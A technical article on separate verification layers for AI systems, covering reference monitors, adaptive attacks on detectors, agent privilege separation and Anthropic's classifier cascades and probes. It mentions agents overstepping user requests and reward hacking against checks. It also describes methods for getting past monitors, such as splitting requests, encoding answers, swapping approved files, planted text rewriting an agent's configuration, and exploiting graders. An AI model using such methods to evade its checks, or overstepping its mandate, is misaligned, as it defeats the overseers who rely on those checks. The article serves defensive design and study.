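# Separate verification layers for AI systems and how they hold up against adaptive attackers

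## What a separate verification layer is and what makes an attacker adaptive

A separate verification layer is a part of an AI system that only judges what another part has written or is about to do. Developers add these layers because people keep finding inputs that make even carefully trained language models give dangerous help or act against their users. The design comes from computer security work in the early 1970s. Much of what researchers know about how it fails comes from image recognition, where they built and broke such checkers well before today's chatbots.

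Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot a chemistry question. A large language model (a neural network that has learned from text and writes its answer piece by piece) drafts a reply. Before the user sees anything, a second, smaller model reads the draft and scores how likely it is to be harmful. A few lines of ordinary code compare the score with a threshold, then either release the draft or replace it with a refusal.

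The network that drafts is the model. The few lines of code are the intervention component, which changes what the system does by steering, editing, blocking or carrying out the model's output. Here the code only blocks, but in an agent that handles someone's mail it would also send the messages. The second network is the verification component, or verifier, which judges an output or action but does not produce it. Meta's Llama Guard is an example; *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes it as a model that classifies conversational input and output. The intervention component and the verifier are named separately, even when they run in one program, because they fail differently. An output may bypass the intervention component even though the verifier judges correctly, or the verifier may wrongly approve an output that the intervention component then releases.

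Separation means keeping the verifier's weights (the numbers that training sets), inputs, workspace or authority out of reach of the part of the system it checks. Separation can be partial, as when a second call to the same model with a fresh prompt separates some of the inputs but none of the weights. A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "separate" in a product description unless the seller specifies what is separate from what.

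A model that checks its own draft can be misled again by whatever misled it while answering. A language model receives its developer's instructions and everybody else's text as one stream, with no strict boundary between them. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) puts this as "LLM inputs are also LLM commands", and reports that one stock phrase could override developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. If a text has led the model to accept a forbidden request, the model starts its review with the same error, because that text is still in its input. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that attackers can subvert the safety reasoning a model does before it answers, which is a similar case, but it did not test review of a finished draft. Self-review may still catch mistakes that no attacker caused.

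### The reference monitor

The security idea behind the design is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer while some of them wrote their own programs. The operating systems of the day had controls against accidents and almost none against a user who meant harm. Anderson's panel proposed to check every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what its user may do. Whatever mechanism does the checking has to meet three requirements:

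- The system must invoke it on every access, with no exceptions.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The mechanism must be small enough that someone could prove it correct, as Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972).

One of the report's examples shows how the requirements can conflict. On a Honeywell machine of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would solve this, but the monitor would then have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also thought the record of successful break-ins was enough to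 show that the system was not tamperproof.

A neural verifier can meet the invocation requirement if the builder connects it so that every output is checked, as in the chatbot above, where no draft leaves without a score. It meets the tamper-proofing requirement only in part. The company can run the verifier on its own server, where neither the model nor the user can change its weights. But *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies Anderson's criteria to AI agents, points out that a monitor that is itself a model is still exposed to the data, even though it is separate from the agent, because its input includes the text of the action it judges. An attacker who cannot change the verifier can therefore still put text into its input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models and found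 that one kind of attack got two of them to generate harmful content instead of blocking it.

A neural verifier plainly fails the requirement that it be small enough to verify. Guard models have billions of weights, while Anderson thought that verifying even a few hundred thousand instructions was hopeless. A proof of correctness also needs an exact definition of "correct", and nobody has one for the judgment "this answer is harmful". Ordinary software can meet the requirement. *Ring-0 by Default* cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct.

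A verifier made of fixed rules has a better claim to the three properties. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three for a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls (its requests to run an outside program, such as one that sends mail). The monitor is the only route to the tools, runs in a process the agent cannot modify, and decides using four layers of deterministic rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes a similar design that keeps every model out of the decision, but concedes that its tamper-proofing is partial and that the piece small enough to verify is a pattern matcher "an adversary can route around". A small checker is provable because it tests for something simple, such as whether a command contains a certain string, so an attacker tries to do the same harm in a form the test doesn't cover. A builder can combine a verifier that handles meaning with one that can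 be proved correct, but so far no single component does both.

### Two kinds of attack and three numbers

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in outside content such as a web page or an email, that redirects a model working for someone else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attacker defies, which is the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. A successful jailbreak usually leaves evidence in the draft that a good reader could find. But with an injection, the model may take an ordinary action, such as forwarding a file, that is wrong only because the user never asked for it, so a verifier that sees the action but not the request has little evidence of the attack.

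The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal. Evaluators count it per attempt or per task, and the two figures can differ greatly. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success and an attacker makes a hundred attempts on each task, the ASR is 1% per attempt but 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, per task.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the verifier wrongly flags. At 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day rejects 10,000 of them. An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show whether a verifier is useful without a false positive rate, because a verifier that blocks everything has an ASR of zero.

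Attackers also differ in how much access they have. An attacker with white-box access can see the defence's architecture, weights, intermediate values and gradients. The gradients show how each small change to the input would change the score. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the system returns. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box attackers into those who receive numerical scores and those who see only the final text. Users of the chatbot above belong to the last group. However, if the company built its verifier from a published guard model, anyone can download the same model and practise attacking it with white-box access.

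### Static tests and attackers who adapt

The easy way to test a verifier is with a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected before anyone knew the defence. Static tests are repeatable and let buyers compare products, but they overstate how well those products work. Young ran 1,445 prompts from 21 attack categories through the ten guard models, and the best of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% correctly. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on novel ones. Young suspects that the benchmark prompts were in the training data. Even the lower figure comes from a fixed list, so it doesn't measure how the model would perform against an attacker who sees what it catches and tries something else.

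An adaptive attacker changes the attack to fit the defence and keeps trying. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes the attacker.

Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, although defenders sometimes object that real attackers will not. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should count as public knowledge. Designers may still keep a design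 private, but they should build and test it on the assumption that attackers know it.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI verifiers a little awkwardly, because they have no key. Petitcolas draws the wider lesson that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. A neural verifier's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, and replacing them means retraining it, so a company that relies on hidden weights has a secret it can't replace quickly.

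A failed attack also doesn't prove that a system is secure. The Air Force had "tiger teams", people hired to try to break into its computers, and as of 1972 none of their known efforts had failed. Anderson argued that if one did fail, the result would depend on the team's skill, and the system's security would still be unknown.

### How the image detectors fell

Image recognition researchers have already built what amount to verification layers, in response to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier (a network that sorts images into categories) gets it wrong. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that resist such images and mostly failed. They then tried something that looked easier, which was to build a detector that flags altered images so that the system can reject them.

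*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One detector was a second network trained to tell natural images from altered ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks from an attacker who did not know it existed. An attacker who knew the detector and its weights could search for images that satisfied both networks, and succeeded every time with alterations only about a tenth larger. On small colour photographs, the detector did poorly even against the unaware attacker, flagging 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks. Attackers defeated all ten detectors, and hiding the weights did not prevent this, since an attacker could train a substitute detector, defeat it, and use the same images against the original. Images that fool one network often fool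 another, even one trained on different data, which is a reason not to rely heavily on separate weights for protection.

A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Only one was a detection method; the rest tried to classify altered images correctly. Seven of the nine appeared strong because they made gradients useless, so the standard attack, which follows gradients, failed. Using attacks that worked around this, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

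By 2020, researchers commonly tested defences adaptively, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences and circumvented every one, although almost all came with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. Those designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without refitting it to their own. One detector compared the classifier's scores before and after adding random noise to the image, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Against an attack designed for it, it caught none, though it still flagged some clean images. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of another detector-based defence had done nearly everything right. At a false positive rate of 5%, its accuracy under attack dropped from 30% to 11% but no further.

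*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is ignored, detecting altered inputs is hardly easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector labels a clean image *x* correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε of it. An image altered by at most ε/2 can then be classified by searching everything within ε/2 of it for an image the detector accepts, and using that image's label. The search always succeeds because *x* itself is in range. Any image it finds is at most ε from *x*, so the detector's label for it must be correct. This gives a classifier that never needs to reject and withstands alterations up to ε/2.

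This construction is useful only as a plausibility check, because the search would take too long for anyone to build anything with it. If a detector is claimed to be 90% accurate against changes of 8/255 per pixel, the claim implies that a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of 4/255 exists. The best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of their papers mentioned this.

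The theorem does not directly apply to chatbots. It concerns small changes to a given input, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, which hardly makes defence easier. The verifier also has to recognise harm rather than tampering. The image problem remains unsolved too. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that language-model researchers were testing their defences against adaptive attackers less well than image researchers had a decade before.

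## Deciding what to keep apart and from which attacker

A builder should decide what to keep apart before choosing a verifier, because isolation is hard to add to a finished system. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with internet routing, which was developed without security in mind. Engineers can now secure it only with an expensive redesign or a protected layer built on top.

In security engineering, privilege separation means splitting a program into parts and giving each part only the permissions it needs, which limits what an attacker gains by taking over one of them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes vertical from horizontal splits. A vertical split gives the parts different levels of authority. Typically, a planner that chooses the tool calls has more authority than a processor that reads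 what the tools return. A horizontal split gives the parts equal authority over different things, so the part that browses the web, for example, cannot touch the user's files. Both kinds of split make the system somewhat less useful, and nobody yet has a general method for choosing the parts. Kim and colleagues also criticize most of the research for testing generic prompt injection in simplified environments.

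A verification layer is a vertical split in which the privileged side judges the other side's work. The builder can keep four things out of the other side's reach: weights, information, workspace and authority.

### Four things to separate

Separating the weights means having a different model do the judging. The builder pays for a second model and avoids the failure in which one model makes the same mistake twice. The benefit depends on how different the two models' mistakes are. The transfer of attacks between image networks was one reason to doubt the benefit, and the nearest test on agents is another. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models from different developers (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require approval before anything dangerous, then showed them 59 commands that disguised a forbidden operation. By majority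 over five runs, the models permitted 53, 56 and 59 of them. At least 50 commands must therefore have got past all three, so swapping one model for another would have helped very little. Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent will confirm its own request, so the numbers would be lower if an attentive person were answering.

Separating the information means that the verifier receives no text from untrusted sources. Attackers then cannot use such text to give the verifier instructions, but the verifier has less context to judge by. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that can veto each step an AI agent proposes in Google's browser. The second model receives only metadata about the step and no unfiltered web content. Google lists it among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

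Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows more clearly what is lost when a verifier is kept apart from the agent it checks. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the tools returned, and it removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. If the agent then tries to delete a job that the user never named, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

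Anthropic also tried giving the classifier more or less information. When the classifier was also given the explanations and tool results, it got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent oversteps while trying to help. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

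Ordinary code can restore some of the lost context more safely by looking up facts, which are a good substitute for a stranger's text where they exist. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hardened the classifier mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

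In a separate workspace, the checked system cannot edit the verifier, its rules or its records. Without this separation, an agent can change the check instead of passing it. Kim and colleagues describe two such flaws in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. Instructions in a web page could lead the agent to overwrite the configuration of the container that confined it, or its own source code, and the change took effect at the next restart. The developers responded to the first flaw by making the configuration read-only. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) adds a safeguard for the rules. Each verifier compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules it receives with the one on record, and a mismatch goes to a human.

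A separate workspace prevents the system from doing some legitimate work. Jing's design, which puts a rule-based gate and an operating-system sandbox around an agent, refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks. The sandbox caused all six refusals because it blocked writing to a temporary folder, which the gate allowed. Only testing revealed that the sandbox, which blocked deletions outside the workspace on one disk volume, allowed them on another.

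Separate authority means that only the gate can release an answer or carry out an action. Otherwise a correct verdict may have no effect. Jing's first version approved a description of the action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Once the executor rechecked the exact bytes before running them, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3%. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval, so Jing made each approval valid only once.

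On 117 disguised commands, the attack success rate was 98.3% with no gate, 43.6% with a simple gate, 30.8% with the full set of roles and 7.7% once Jing added the sandbox. Much of the protection came from the sandbox, which limits commands whatever the verdict. The test was static, since Jing froze the benchmark before trying any version on it.

Authority to block an action adds delay, and a person or an automated system has to exercise it. People can be less reliable at this than a classifier. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early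 in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts, which looks like ordinary fatigue.

Published systems seldom use all four separations. Claude Code and Chrome separate information and authority, but their verifiers come from the same developer as the agents they check. Chrome's critic is built with Gemini, like its planner, and Claude Code's classifier ran on another Anthropic model. Jing separates workspace and authority and uses no models in the gate. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found that only OpenHands and Nanobrowser separated privileges between their parts.

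### Three attackers

Two of the attackers are the user who attempts a jailbreak and the third party who plants a prompt injection. Kim and colleagues also use these two categories, and their third is an insider who has poisoned the model or its memory.

For a verification layer, the more useful third case is the agent being checked. An agent rewarded for passing a check may find ways to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without malice or an outside attacker. If a company trains an agent on the verifier's verdicts, each undeserved pass makes the agent more likely to repeat the trick, so training acts as an adaptive attacker with a very large number of attempts. Jing likewise assumes that, at run time, the agent is the adversary and controls everything it emits.

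| What is separate | Against the user | Against a third party who plants text | Against an agent rewarded for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Some help: an input fitted to the model may fail on the verifier | Some help, for the same reason | Some help: the agent has to learn another model's errors |
| Information | Little help: the user's own text is usually what needs judging | The most help: planted text cannot address the verifier directly | Some help: the agent cannot argue its case |
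| Workspace | Matters only if the user can reach the verifier's files | Stops planted text from making the agent rewrite the checks | The most help: the agent cannot edit its tests or its score |
| Authority | Stops an answer from going out unjudged | Stops a hijacked agent from acting unjudged | Stops the agent from skipping a check or reusing an approval |

A public chatbot without tools mainly faces the attacker in the first column, and a builder who puts most of their effort into hiding text from its verifier is defending against the wrong attacker. An assistant that reads mail faces the second, and a training run faces the third. Many agents face all three. Their builders should separate authority first, because the other separations achieve little if the system can act without a verdict.

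### What has to cross the boundary

These separations stop tampering, in which the attacker changes the verifier, its rules or its verdict, but not deception, in which an intact verifier approves something it should block. A verifier needs some information about the action it judges, because without any it would have to approve everything or block everything. The attacker influences that information by writing the prompt, planting the text that shaped the action, or choosing the action, and can therefore search for a harmful action that looks harmless to the verifier.

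One reply is that a verifier can gather its own evidence, as Claude Code's classifier does when it checks whether a repository is public. This leaves the attacker fewer facts to fake, but the attacker can still deceive the verifier about questions that no lookup can settle, such as whether "clean up the PR" was permission to overwrite a project's history.

The same reasoning applies to a component that acts, and *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off there. One agent reads bug reports from strangers and cannot change anything. A second agent repairs the code but sees only short hints from the first, never the reports. With no hints, the system repaired no bugs and no attack succeeded. With hints of up to 100 characters, it repaired 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as an unprotected agent, at roughly twice the cost. When the researchers varied the limit between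 50 and 200 characters, longer hints led to more repairs and more successful attacks.

The researchers also attacked the 100-character version using knowledge of its design. The agent that read the reports forwarded the attacker's text every time, but the acting agent, with a detector screening its hints, carried out the harmful command in only 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked again, so a persistent attacker would be relying on luck. They left out multi-turn attacks because of the expense, and a stronger attacker might do better.

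A verifier that reads no natural language looks like an exception, since a number cannot carry an instruction. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents on this idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The attack success rate fell to zero for a shopping agent, a scheduling agent and a bug-fixing agent. The shopping and scheduling agents lost no usefulness, but the bug-fixing agent solved 45.0% of its tasks instead of 68.3%, because reducing a bug report to file numbers and categories removes much of its information.

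Some component still has to turn the stranger's text into those values, and the stranger can mislead it or take it over. In the shopping agent, a model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product, and a dishonest review can earn a 10. The agent uses the median score, which limits the effect of one dishonest review but not of many. Jacob and colleagues say that their method does not prevent deception. ElBendary finds the same weakness in a system whose verifiers are ordinary code. An agent that parses text could produce a record that is valid in form but built to exploit a gap in the checks. In Jing's tests, 4 of 18 attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted only typed records, though 18 attacks are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

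The weak point then moves to the component that converts text into data. This helps because an attacker who controls the converter can only pick from values the designer allowed, provided the fields are narrow. A field that accepts free text can still carry the attacker's instructions. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) replayed 649 injections that had all succeeded against a single agent. When the messages were put into JSON, a standard format of labelled fields, 14.18% of the injections still worked. Splitting the agent by privilege instead left 0.31% working, and combining the two left none, again in a static test.

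### An email assistant, part by part

One example is Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, which arranges meetings by email and can see the user's calendar. A malicious correspondent got private calendar details out of the unprotected agent in 63% of threads, but in none when the agent used their split. The table adds a verifier and a gate to their design.

| Component | What it reads | What it can change | Who could influence it |
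|---|---|---|---|
| Reader (a model) | Incoming mail | A list of times from fixed slots, and a sealed note about the meeting | Anyone who sends mail |
| Planner (a model) | The user's request, the calendar, the list of times | Nothing directly; it proposes a reply or a calendar entry | The user; a sender, through the times and through old calendar entries |
| Writer (a model) | The times to offer | The draft reply | The planner, and whoever influenced the planner |
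| Verifier (a different model) | The user's request and the proposed action | Its verdict | The user; the planner and the sender, through the action |
| Gate (ordinary code) | The verdict and the exact message it covers | Sends mail, writes to the calendar, adds to the log | The developers, if no model can write to its files |

The last column is where the builder will find mistakes, provided they trace each input back to its original author. Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Code, where one agent can hand part of a job to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in the place where the user's message would normally be, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction at the moment of delegation, while the classifier can still identify who wrote it.

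The email assistant has a less obvious case. The planner arranges a meeting without reading the sealed note, which holds details such as the location in the sender's own words. But the note is then stored in the calendar, which the planner does read. The next time the user asks for a meeting, a stranger's text may reach the one model the design was meant to protect. Jacob and colleagues tested single threads with calendars they had generated themselves, so their zero does not cover this. A builder can fix it by giving the planner only the busy and free times.

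The note also raises the boundary problem for the verifier. If the verifier reads the note, the sender can use it to pass text to the verifier. If the gate inserts the note after approval, the note goes unchecked, and the user may find a fraudulent payment link in a calendar entry that the assistant made. Ordinary code could remove links and cap the length, leaving the sender room for little more than a false address.

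## Checking a chat model with separately trained classifiers

A chatbot that only answers questions has a simpler boundary than an email assistant because it cannot send money or delete files. Any harm it does lies in the text of its answers, and its verifier has to judge text that the attacker helped shape. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of one such verifier, Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version appeared in early 2025, and a version that uses much less compute followed in January 2026. The company also tested two systems in between, so the effect of each change is fairly easy to follow.

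The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert usually cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an attacker needs a method that gets reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question, and that a single leaked answer is much less useful.

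### The constitution and the two classifiers

The constitution is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted entries are meant to limit refusals of harmless questions.

Sharma and colleagues use language models to turn this list into training data. A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add harmless conversations from contractors. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate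 fresh data without waiting for real attacks.

They fine-tune (train further) two language models on this data: an input classifier, which judges the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which judges the response while Claude is writing it, because users expect to see text as it appears. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, ordinary code stops the response.

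The output classifier is awkward to train because it has to predict the end of a response from its beginning. At first, Sharma and colleagues train each token's estimate to match the label of the whole response. They then gradually replace that estimate with the highest one so far, because in use, a lower estimate cannot restart a response that the system has already stopped.

### Two sets of results from 2025

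Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a defence to measure its strength. It invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They knew the system's architecture but could see only its outputs. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the system to answer ten forbidden questions.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed the guarded model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An automatic grader measured detail by comparing each answer with a list of key facts, and the best reports mostly relied on exploiting the grader. Some participants asked a milder question whose answer overlapped with the forbidden answer, and others got the model to produce very long answers that contained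 many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the responses correctly, but a programming error in the intervention component let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat site, so Sharma and colleagues built a second system that covered only chemical weapons. It had smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase in refusals was not statistically significant. When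 the researchers applied the same improved methods to the prototype's wider constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38% refusal rate come from different systems, though people often quote them together. The bounty hunters never attacked the system with the 0.38% refusal rate. Its robustness figure comes from a static test on synthetic jailbreak prompts, in which the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

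In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 partway through. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. In the last two days four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the participants had two advantages a real attacker would lack: an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

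### The gap between prompt and response

One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the response, so an attacker could split the evidence between them. In one kind of attack, the prompt breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for Claude to put together. In another, the prompt sets up a code for Claude to answer in. The response then looks harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier never receives.

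Sharma and colleagues anticipated the second kind of attack and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to establish a code. But the classifier then has to recognise the code before Claude has used it. Because the attacker here is the user, withholding the prompt from the output classifier mainly removed evidence it could have used.

Such disguises also make Claude's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions under two attacks of this kind. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and receive a bad answer. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

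Their remedy is the exchange classifier, which judges each response together with its prompt. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the response arrives, a batch of tokens at a time. The researchers gave their existing type of input classifier both sides of the conversation, with no special training. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read every response.

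The researchers compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate was 2.1 times as high for the old pair. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%, so its greater robustness did not come from refusing more.

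The comparison is confounded because the old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. The newer model may have been harder to jailbreak, or it may have been better at following elaborate codes, which would help the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the earlier work found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. On a sample of the bounty attacks, Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of about 16% with no safety training, 14% with safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers added. This is good evidence about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it does not settle the question for the two later models.

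The old output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers resist attacks better, so some of the improvement may come from size alone. Chance could explain much of it too, since the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it sees the prompt, which contains the key to the code, so it doesn't have to guess as the output classifier did. Seeing the prompt only partly solves the problem, because the verifier still has to understand the code, and at least one universal jailbreak got through.

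### The cascade

Reading every conversation with a large classifier is expensive, and nearly all conversations are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a cheap check on all traffic passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, scores every exchange.
2. If the score is below a deliberately low threshold, the response continues.
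3. If the score is above it, the main classifier scores the same exchange. This happens for about 10% of traffic.
4. The system refuses only if the main classifier also gives a high score.

A false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing time and the user never notices it, so the small classifier can be set to flag exchanges on weak evidence. A miss is much worse, because the main classifier receives only the exchanges that the small one flags and cannot catch an attack in any other, however good it is. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their own red-team examples.

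If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, running the small one on all traffic uses about 0.33 units per exchange and the main one adds an average of 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the figure the researchers report. They measured a 5.4-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier, but engineering improvements had already cut the newer main classifier's compute to a third, so the cascade contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

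Testers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore shows only what those participants achieved for the rewards offered.

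### The linear probe

After the cascade was added, most of the remaining computation was in the small classifier, which had to process every conversation from the beginning. But Claude has already processed the conversation to answer it. At each token, its network computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input.

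For each token *t*, the probe multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds a constant:

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b,  pₜ = σ(zₜ)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, W holds one weight for each of them, and b is the constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%. Cunningham and colleagues use the activations from every layer because probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. They estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs under a million operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

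A single token can produce a high score by accident, and one high score is enough to stop a response. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The system now treats content as harmful only if the evidence persists for about a phrase. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best of the sizes tested, and much longer ones did worse. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it can store one number instead of 16.

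The training labels cause a further problem because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only the first later turns harmful. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that paragraph harmless in the first exchange and for calling it harmful in the second. This would push its estimate towards 50%, even though the paragraph is harmless in both.

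Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the tokens unequally:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It equals −log p if the exchange is harmful (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless (y = 0). The weight wₜ comes from a softmax, which divides a total of 1 among the tokens and gives most of it to those with the highest scores. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the softmax favours those tokens.

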